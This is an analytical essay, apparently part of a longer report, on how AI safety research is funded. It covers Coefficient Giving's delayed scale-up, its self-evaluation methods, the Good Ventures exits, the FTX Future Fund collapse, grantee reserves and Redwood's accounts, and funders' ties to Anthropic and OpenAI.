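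Peter Favaloro, then setting up a new technical team at Coefficient, answered one of these critics before the 2025 call for proposals opened. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending, but said that when staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

How much harm the delay did depends largely on how one reads that remark. If the field could have used 2025's $157 million a year earlier, Coefficient withheld more than $100 million of useful funding. If there were few good projects to fund, the loss was much smaller. Favaloro's check is flawed because a funder with no application form and few academic contacts will find few projects, even if it could have had many by asking. Mendel, one of the grantmakers who joined the team, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. In late 2024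 a researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing time, and a search for projects that were ready to fund would have found only that request. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and the eventual $1 million grant led to Theorem, a startup that works on proving software correct.

Some independent funders moved earlier. AISTOF, the pooled fund for urgent gaps, began in September 2023 and had raised more than $10 million and paid out more than $7 million, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, a profile of the fund's manager. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* gives later totals of over $30 million raised and more than 150 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $5.4 million in the 11 months to March 2024, though not all of it for technical research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, made the first research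 grants from its own fund in April 2024, according to its *AI Safety Fund*.

Coefficient Giving later said it was glad that AISTOF had been funding technical work independently before Coefficient scaled up. AISTOF filled part of the gap but was much too small to fill all of it. Berger attributes Coefficient's change of mind to progress in AI, rather than to anything a smaller funder had demonstrated.

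Favaloro took over the technical grants in late 2024, after Coefficient failed to find a senior outside hire. The new call for proposals followed early in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* justified the urgency by saying that many researchers and developers now expected human-level AI within a decade. According to Coefficient Giving, staff had concluded that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research and was short mainly of money and talent. With three grant investigators and a changed approval process, the team more than tripled its giving.

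Coefficient corrected itself, but about 16 months after its head of technical grants had publicly described the problem. Conditions for a correction were also unusually favourable. The decisive evidence came from AI companies' new models, which everyone could see, so no grantee had to complain and no grant had to fail publicly. The remedy was to spend more, which nearly everyone in the field welcomes. If Coefficient had spent years supporting a method that didn't work, its staff could have corrected that mistake only by reaching an uncomfortable conclusion about people they knew and had encouraged, probably without such dramatic evidence.

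The correction may also make the opposite mistake more likely. By September 2026 Coefficient had shortened its investigations, and most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year, according to Coefficient Giving. Mendel thinks the technical team's grants did about as much good per dollar in 2025 as before, even though the team made roughly three times as many. He may be right, but this is the team's own estimate, and most of the research the grants paid for had barely begun. Berger wrote in 2025 that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out.

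### What Coefficient's own checks could reveal

Coefficient looks for its own mistakes in several ways, most visibly in the annual review where Berger admitted the slow start. He also wrote there that for some years nobody had clearly been in charge of work on AI information security, such as protecting models from theft, although Coefficient had recognised early that it mattered. He said he hadn't predicted how strongly opponents of AI safety regulation would organise, and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped.

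Few foundations volunteer this much about their mistakes. These admissions concern strategy, though, and Berger doesn't say which technical grants had been disappointing. That is understandable, since naming them would embarrass people who depend on Coefficient. But without the names, other funders can't learn from those mistakes, and a researcher who thinks one of the grants succeeded has nothing specific to dispute.

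Open Philanthropy's 2022 review *How accurate are our predictions?* reported that staff had attached about 2,850 forecasts to grants, of which 743 had come due and been scored. These forecasts are a limited check on the funder's mistakes, because staff choose what to forecast and generally score the results themselves. An investigator who gives a laboratory an 80% chance of publishing three papers in two years may be perfectly calibrated even if the papers turn out to be useless.

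In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for arguments against its own assumptions. Entrants could address how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2043, or how likely humanity would be to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070. The contest drew 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000. Several winners argued that Open Philanthropy was too worried. One first prize went to economists who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another to an essay disputing a popular argument that AI systems would suddenly escape their training. The judges said they didn't endorse every conclusion and that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners.

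Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament the institute had run in 2022, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert in the tournament put it at 3%.

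Paying people to disagree was a good sign, but the contest was unlikely to uncover the mistake Open Philanthropy was making at the time. One person was handling most of its technical safety grants, and essays on how dangerous AI was and when it would arrive would not have revealed that. The most prominent challenges also pushed towards less urgency. In his 2026 letter, Berger wrote that new models had been reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts had predicted, and that people who expected AGI soon had been more accurate than he had. The sceptics' forecasts of extinction by 2100 may still prove right, but the scepticism Open Philanthropy rewarded was probably unhelpful as advice on how quickly to spend in 2023.

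Coefficient also surveys the field. In 2020 it asked about 200 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had helped them get there. The answers helped it decide which courses, events and writings to support. The sample left out people who had looked for such work and given up, so the survey was better at showing what had worked than what had driven people away.

Another check is to employ people who question the funder's strategy. Several of Coefficient's longest-serving researchers on AI strategy left in 2025, among them Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith. Berger welcomed the growth of outside organisations that do such work, but he also saw a growing need for researchers who could turn it into plans for grants. Ozzie Gooen, who writes about effective altruism, heard that the team comparing priorities across global catastrophic risks had ended in mid-2025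 and that most of its members had moved to other teams. He knew of no public announcement. If his second-hand account is accurate, Coefficient was losing some of its in-house critics just as its spending rose sharply.

Anonymous grantee surveys might overcome grantees' reluctance to criticise. The best known are run by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a US nonprofit. A foundation pays CEP to survey its grantees in confidence, and CEP reports the average answers and compares them with those for hundreds of other funders. The comparison matters because grantees tend to rate their funders highly. The survey includes a question about how much pressure applicants felt to change their priorities to win the grant. The answers would give Coefficient a direct but rough measure of how much successful applicants adapted to win funding.

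Anonymous surveys of grantees can reveal problems with a funder. In 2010 Jeff Raikes, then chief executive of the Gates Foundation, published results from a Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) survey in which grantees rated the foundation below other funders on many aspects of working with it. They found its goals unclear and thought it didn't understand theirs. But grantees are better placed to judge whether a funder answers emails and explains its decisions than whether it has chosen the right field. CEP also offers a survey of rejected applicants, though this still misses people who never applied. In a small field, respondents may also be identifiable, since a sharp comment about an unusual research topic can reveal who wrote it.

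### An outside evaluation that reported failure

The Gates Foundation has also paid outsiders to evaluate one of its largest education programmes. From the 2009–10 school year, the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching supported three school districts, in Florida, Tennessee and Pennsylvania, and four charter school networks in California. They agreed to rate teachers partly by their pupils' progress and partly by classroom observation, and to use the ratings to decide whom to hire, train, promote, pay more or dismiss. The foundation hoped this would give pupils, especially poor pupils from ethnic minorities, better teachers and much better results.

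The programme cost about $575 million, and the foundation supplied about $212 million of that. The foundation also paid the research organisation RAND and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate it over six years. They compared pupils' results at the participating sites with those of similar schools in the same states, before and after the programme began. In the final report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues concluded that the programme had not achieved its goals for pupils. Achievement, graduation and access to good teachers were not dramatically better than at the comparison schools, and some effects on test scores were negative. The sites had introduced the new ratings, but few teachers received poor ones.

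The evaluators could not say exactly why the foundation's program had failed. Schools had only partly carried out some of the policies, and other schools were adopting similar ones under state law. The effects may also have needed more time, or the idea may have been wrong. So even a long and careful evaluation did not settle whether the foundation should have put more effort into the program or never started it.

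In October 2017, after the evaluators had published interim results but before their final report came out, Bill Gates said the foundation would stop investing directly in new initiatives based on teacher evaluation. It planned to spend about $1.7 billion on American public schools over five years, much of it on networks of schools that would choose their own solutions. The foundation did find its mistake and change course, but this took eight years, and it decided for itself what the consequence would be. It could also have chosen not to commission the study, and the public would then have known much less about the failure.

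AI safety has few measures of success comparable to state test scores, and no comparison group like a neighbouring school district that went without a programme. Outside evaluators could still assess parts of the field. For instance, they could compare the careers of people a training programme narrowly accepted with those of people it narrowly rejected. They could not use this method to assess a theory of alignment that cannot be tested for years.

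### What peer review would catch

Scientific agencies have specialists score proposals to try to catch mistakes before spending money. If Coefficient did this, it would bring in outside reviewers and create a record of their disagreements. The reviewers might also notice that a proposal repeats old work, which a generalist grantmaker could miss.

Peer-review scores carry some information. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After they allowed for applicants' earlier records and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants in the best-scoring fifth and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group.

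Both analyses cover only funded grants, because an unfunded proposal has no results to count. Citations are also a doubtful measure of a paper's value in AI safety, since a popular paper may not help with the systems that matter. Reviewers can judge only what applicants send, and in October 2023 Coefficient had no application form for technical safety research, so a review panel would have had very little to read.

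## When donors change their priorities or lose their money

A laboratory that does excellent work can still lose its funding because its donor loses interest or goes broke. Both have happened to AI safety groups. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder, disappeared within days. In 2024 Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, decided to stop funding several lines of work.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

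In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Its other giving would generally keep growing. The foundation explained that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to have fewer strategies and feel more committed to them. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

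Five per cent of what Good Ventures paid out on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023 is about $29 million, so the exits were small for the donors. They mattered far more to the people who lost the money. Outsiders had trouble finding out who those people were because neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes or organisations, as someone pointed out in a question posted later that year, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*. One reader named wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, some gene editing, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Berger described digital minds as a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore.

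Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on Good Ventures' money for much of its work over the previous 18 months, including studies of shrimp and insect welfare. Within a few months of the announcement, the Navigation Fund had promised to support the insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It had raised some money for research on digital sentience but had no long-term commitments for it.

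Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks. He also warned that staff would now set a higher bar for grants likely to take up Good Ventures' limited time and attention. The 5% figure does not reflect this higher bar, which also affected applicants in areas that Good Ventures continued to fund.

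On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now willing to fund work on digital minds. The foundation would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a huge change, since it was working more and more with other donors. The update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. A researcher who had left work on digital minds in 2024 for lack of money would have waited about 15 months to learn that the field's largest donor had reversed its position.

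### Reputation, attention and responsibility

The best-known critic of the exits is Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In a podcast interview, he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a project had to be good and *obviously* low in reputational risk, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided". They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, and it sent a written response, which they read at the end.

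Habryka has a stake in the dispute. Lightcone lost its Open Philanthropy funding, and he believes the couple's giving does harm overall, a view he expected most readers to reject. But he also knew many of the staff, and Moskovitz accepted part of his account in a public exchange after the announcement. Moskovitz agreed that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", trusting Habryka's sense of the staff's feelings over his own. He said he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it.

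Moskovitz said reputation was not the full explanation. He at first endorsed a reader's guess that he and Tuna had strong opinions about anything that might hurt their public standing or seem "weird" in damaging ways, but withdrew his endorsement because people kept reducing the guess to public relations. He wrote that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all scarcer than money. He considered funding insect welfare for a long time but was not convinced, and would have preferred that someone who believed in it take over. He worried that the topic of digital minds would encourage people to think that concern about AI depends on machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films.

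Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money paid for. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him anyway, and a public clarification helped only a little. He no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He could not know every grantee, and he had disagreed with too many results to trust the process by default. He wrote of Open Philanthropy, "I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either".

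Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, so Habryka thought this amounted to blacklisting certain methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz replied that he had tried to make finer distinctions and failed, because his impressions of a grant when he approved it did not predict its results well enough. He would rather forgo some value than stay responsible for a community he disagreed with.

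Habryka's claim about the effect on grants is better supported than his claim about the donor's motives. He predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but called Habryka's other word, "huge", a judgement call. Habryka also argued that Open Philanthropy avoided anything close to right of centre. Critics pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and in 2021 to a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union, but the second grant predates the change he was describing. Coefficient later acknowledged that some conservative policy groups may not suit Good Ventures, which supports his argument. So does the 2025 decision to consider a wider range of such work, since it implies that the range had been narrower.

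Either fear for their reputation or a sense of responsibility would lead a donor to drop controversial grantees, so outsiders can't easily tell which is the motive. The motive matters less to a grantee than the fact that the donors overruled their grantmaker on principle. Convincing Coefficient's staff that a project is good may not be enough if the donors would be uncomfortable paying for it.

### What a donor owes its grantees

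Moskovitz and Tuna's defenders replied that nobody is entitled to their money. One pointed out that almost everyone gives less to these causes than Moskovitz does, and that this would still be true after the exits. The couple had paid for years of work that few others would fund. They kept supporting all their main causes and told grantees about the exits before announcing them publicly. A donor who could never stop funding a cause would also be slower to start funding one, which would hurt the next neglected field.

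Another reader accepted most of this but argued that a dominant funder owes the grantees it drops more patience than a small one does. Its earlier grants helped create the organisations and jobs that now depend on it, so when it leaves, many people in the same specialty need new support at once. He compared this to US labour law, which requires more notice for a mass layoff than for an individual dismissal. He asked when the exits would happen, but Good Ventures' announcement did not include a timetable.

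His argument is only about how donors leave, and it doesn't restrict what they fund. It also shows why the lack of a public list mattered. Good Ventures said it hoped other donors would take over some of the work, but without a list, those donors had to guess which groups needed help. There may have been good reasons to keep particular names private, but a list of sub-causes would have embarrassed few grantees.

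Moskovitz argued that his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors, not from its formal structure. He offered to leave its board or to enlarge it to dilute his vote. He is probably right that leaving would have changed little, since he would still have decided where his money went. Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the shortage, saying its staff had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to help other donors give. Moskovitz had no first-hand knowledge of this but said he was sorry if it had happened. He added that he had worried less about the lack of other donors once FTX appeared.

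### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund quickly became a second major source of money for AI safety and related causes. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's whole team resigned. In an open letter reported by Fortune (2022), they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

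Redwood Research, for example, never received the $6.6 million the Future Fund had promised it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay, estimates that AI safety lost roughly $32 million a year in grants when the fund ended. That figure is best read as an order of magnitude, since the fund lasted only about nine months.

Grantees who had already been paid could be asked to return the money, because bankruptcy law allows a failed company's administrators to recover some payments it made before the failure, including gifts, for its creditors. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI 2023) summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers had been left without promised funds while others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. By the time of the *FTX Examiner Report*, the administrators had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without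 suing anyone. They started with the largest donations and concluded that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it recovered. Even so, many people who had received under $50,000 got letters demanding it back.

How badly FTX's collapse hurt a grantee depended mostly on how much of its grant it had already spent and who else supported it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI alignment, still had most of its grant. ARC explained in *Funding from FTX* that it would set the money aside and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs.

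Lightcone received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it on the projects that FTX wanted to support. According to Habryka, it ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It offered FTX's administrators a large part of its assets and cash, but they rejected the offer without making a counter-offer. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, and it declined. Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosted several effective altruism projects, agreed to return its FTX money, which one commenter in *Habryka's quick takes* put at about $22 million. The time limit for new claims in the United States has since passed, although *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* warns that large grantees in other countries may still face a small legal risk.

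No one fully replaced the fund's giving, but Open Philanthropy invited some of the affected grantees to apply for funding. This made AI safety more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna just as its second-largest source of money disappeared. Moskovitz's reputation also suffered, because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

Better review of the Future Fund's grants would not have prevented any of this, because the fortune behind them would have failed however good the grants were. Grantees could protect themselves only by asking where the money came from and keeping other funders. Researchers who had done neither were in trouble for reasons unrelated to their research.

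### How long a grantee can last

The more an organisation depends on one funder, the less time it has to adjust if that funder leaves. Suppose two organisations each raise and spend $5 million a year and hold $2.5 million in reserve, enough for six months' spending. One gets 70% of its income from a single funder and the other gets 30%. If that funder stops paying without notice, everyone else keeps giving and neither organisation cuts its spending, the first runs out of money in about nine months and the second in 20 months.

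| | 70% from one funder | 30% from one funder |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost per year | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Income that remains | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Time until reserves run out, with no cuts | 8.6 months | 20 months |
| Immediate cut needed to last a year | 20% | None |

The number of months an organisation can keep spending at its current rate is its months of reserves divided by the share of income it has lost. With six months in reserve, the first organisation, which loses 70% of its income, can last about 8.6 months, and the second, which loses 30%, can last 20. To cover a $5 million budget for a year, the first has $1.5 million in income and $2.5 million in reserves, so it must cut spending by a fifth at once. If it waits six months in the hope of finding a new donor, it will have $1.5 million for the second half of the year against planned spending of $2.5 million,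 and the cut becomes 40%. Because most of a research group's budget is salaries, that probably means dismissing two people in five.

The calculation assumes that the other donors stay, which is often doubtful. Some may leave too because they take the main funder's departure as a sign that something is wrong. Others may be giving money from the same fortune. Suppose the second organisation also gets 20% of its income from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, where nearly half the money is Moskovitz's. If he withdrew everywhere and the Fund's grant shrank in proportion, the organisation would lose about 39% of its income and last about 15 months instead of 20.

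According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart Research, a small AI safety group, tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough to pay eight full-time staff and its other costs for about a year. It said it might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically. The example shows how little time a small organisation may have to find a new funder, though it doesn't show that a single funder caused the crisis.

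Notice from a funder can give an organisation as much time to find new money as a larger reserve would. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.87 million for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant* describes the money as an "exit grant" covering approximately one year of operations. If the 70% funder in the example paid for one more year before leaving, the first organisation would have 20.6 months to find new money, slightly more than the second has without notice.

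Longer notice doesn't guarantee that anyone will replace the money. The MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of nuclear security work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field and made final grants intended to last until the end of 2023. Its grantees had over two years, far longer than FTX's had, to look for other donors, finish projects or close in an orderly way, but no foundation of similar size took MacArthur's place. If MacArthur's experience is a guide, a gradual but complete exit from AI safety by Good Ventures would spare researchers a sudden shock, but the field would still end up much smaller unless new donors had arrived in the meantime.

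### Redwood's missing revenue

Redwood Research appears to be a case of a funder pulling out. Its tax returns, as reported in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, show that revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites this drop as a sign of how fragile independent safety research is, but allows that the end of a grant cycle could explain it.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
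|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $9.4 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

Under US accounting rules, a charity generally records an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it, even if the money is meant for later years. A laboratory with one large multi-year grant can therefore report a very high income one year and almost none the next, while paying its staff throughout.

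Redwood's accounts fit this pattern. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months. An outside review of Redwood's funding could find only one other early grant, $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The two grants total $11.97 million, almost exactly the contributions Redwood reported for 2022. The match would be a coincidence if the Fund's grant came in another year, but it strongly suggests that Redwood recorded the full Open Philanthropy grant at once. Had Redwood spread that grant evenly over the 18 months, only about $3 million would have appeared in its 2022 accounts, and other donors would have had to supply the remaining $9 million.

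The same reasoning applies to 2023. That year Open Philanthropy recommended another $5.3 million for Redwood, and its *Constellation* records $3 million for a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood ran. Together they would account for 88% of the year's contributions. Redwood could spend some of that money in 2024 without reporting any of it as 2024 revenue.

Its spending did fall sharply, but the lack of new grants was probably not the main reason. The office became a separate charity in 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. Another database, GrantExec, reports in *Redwood Research Group Inc* that Redwood gave away about $5.1 million that year, including one grant of $4.9 million. It doesn't name the recipient, which was probably the new charity. Without those grants, Redwood's 2023 expenses would have been about $7.5 million, still well over twice the 2024 figure. Four of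 the technical staff on its 2023 return also left between June and November that year, so Redwood was already smaller before 2024 began.

Redwood's 2024 loss should have reduced its net assets to $5.4 million, but Redwood reported $6.5 million. Some adjustment outside ordinary revenue and expenses added about $1.1 million, and the returns contain no explanation for it. This doesn't change the conclusion that Redwood had enough left for more than two years at its 2024 rate of spending.

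Open Philanthropy also did not abandon Redwood. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $1.1 million for Redwood's work with outside researchers, tied to the 2025 call for proposals, and the much larger commitments of late 2025 and 2026 followed. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Open Philanthropy withdrew in 2024, but those accounts do not show whether Redwood asked for money that year.

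Redwood was also better placed than most grantees to get early warning of its main funder's plans, because Karnofsky sat on its board until November 2023 and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, until August 2024. These board seats made a surprise unlikely, but Coefficient now discourages such relationships because they put the funder's staff in charge of an organisation they are supposed to judge.

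## When donors' wealth comes from the AI companies being examined

In 2017, before he joined Redwood's board, Karnofsky took a seat on the board of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, as part of a grant from Open Philanthropy. The OpenAI seat was more consequential and was the first of several ties between the field's main funders and the companies whose systems their grantees study.

### The OpenAI grant

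Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, paid as $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and much less from the money. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

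Staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, a leading developer would probably influence the outcome far more than any group devoted only to reducing risk. They wanted to be close to one, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind qualified. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

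Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two researchers at its grantee OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views. Readers could take these ties into account, but five months later Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures.

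It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews, and a deeper one before any renewal, to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant wrote that OpenAI's Sam Altman had offered the seat as a friendly invitation and hadn't needed to trade it for the money. According to another comment, it is generally difficult to show what a board member changed.

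The grant bought influence but no shares. Neither Tuna and Moskovitz nor their foundation own any of OpenAI, according to Forbes India.

### Shares in Anthropic

By 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei were running a new company, Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million funding round that May, and Anthropic (2021) lists Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (later Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic) among the other investors. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, so the FTX fortune was also tied to Anthropic.

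Anthropic's first investors therefore included people or organisations behind four of the largest funders of AI safety. The table also includes the OpenAI Foundation and uses Manifund's estimates of how much each funder gives.

| Funder | Tie to an AI company | Share of 2025 giving | Expected share of 2026 giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 | 72.2% | 54.0% |
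| SFF | Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 round | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Macroscopic | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 under an earlier name | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021 and used to run Google | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI | 0% | 13.5% |

These five funders supplied about 86% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and should supply about 77% in 2026. These percentages show how common the ties are but don't measure their strength. Some investors may have sold their shares, and the couple's stake was small compared with the rest of their wealth. Forbes India estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025, when Moskovitz's fortune and Good Ventures together came to about $21 billion.

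Moskovitz would have a tie to an AI developer even if he had never invested in Anthropic. Most of his wealth came from Facebook, now Meta, which builds its own frontier models. METR included Meta, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in a 2026 assessment of frontier risks, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". A spokesperson later told the New York Times that the couple did this to avoid profiting personally. An Associated Press story carried by WFTV said the nonprofit's name is not public.

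Transferring the shares to a nonprofit addresses the crudest suspicion, that the couple might fund research or withhold funding from it to make themselves richer. They still have an interest in the share price, because a higher price means more money for causes they care about. If the nonprofit still holds every share and the stake has not been diluted, it could have been worth $2 billion or more when Anthropic listed in November 2026.

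Coefficient has a stricter rule for its own investments in for-profit companies. In October 2026 it made it standard practice to give any equity it receives from AI and biosecurity companies to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies it funds, which is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent.

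This is a better safeguard than an undisclosed nonprofit, because anyone can see who ends up with the shares. But Coefficient still has an indirect interest. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, so a large gain on the shares could save it money it would otherwise have given for nets. That is a weak reason to favour a company, probably much weaker than friendship.

Karnofsky's personal ties to Anthropic are the most visible. He married Daniela Amodei, now the company's president, and joined its technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models.

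### The money that arrives with the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion and gave a market value to three large sources of charitable money.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion. When any of its 5,300 employees donate shares, the company adds a matching gift of its own stock. Outside investors bear part of that cost. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that the promised giving appears as a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

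Little of this money can reach charities yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of it will go to causes unrelated to AI. One co-founder plans to donate to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Donors may also give less than expected. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money.

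The OpenAI Foundation can already spend money, though most of its wealth is also in shares. Its 26% stake in OpenAI's business made up much of the Foundation's roughly $130 billion valuation after the company restructured in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that some philanthropic leaders doubt its independence from the company. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, called an early $40.5 million round of grants "embarrassingly small". The OpenAI Foundation has since said it would spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW, and Manifund expects about a quarter of that to go to AI safety.

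Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10% a year, they would add $37 billion to annual giving. Alexander Berger's forecast is similar, at about $40 billion. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two companies' stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

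### More funders, but similar fortunes

Even a small share of $37 billion would greatly increase AI safety funding. If 5% of it, or $1.85 billion a year, went to the field, and everyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic gave what Manifund expects for 2026, the total would be about $3.45 billion. Coefficient's share would fall from 54% to 29%, so the field would no longer lose most of its money if Coefficient withdrew. But wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic would then supply 54%, the same share that Coefficient supplies now.

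Nobody knows whether 5% is the right figure, but the example shows why the number of donors is a poor measure of independence. Several thousand Anthropic employees may disagree about what to fund, which would help a researcher whose project Coefficient had turned down. But their money would all come from the same company, so a researcher who wanted to study that company critically would gain much less.

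The new donors may also rely on the same advisers. Coefficient Giving seeks donors who plan to give more than $250,000 a year. Its *Custom grant portfolios* describes a private donor who already picks individual grants from its AI safety and farm animal recommendations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project as likely to benefit too. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than knowing Anthropic employees.

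Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In July 2026 he said there was a great deal of room for other organisations and approaches, and that he did not expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". He was discussing growth across many causes, and he may prove right about philanthropy as a whole. But in AI safety, Coefficient starts with more than half the money and an established team, and a busy engineer who suddenly has $10 million to give away will probably want someone else to vet the grants.

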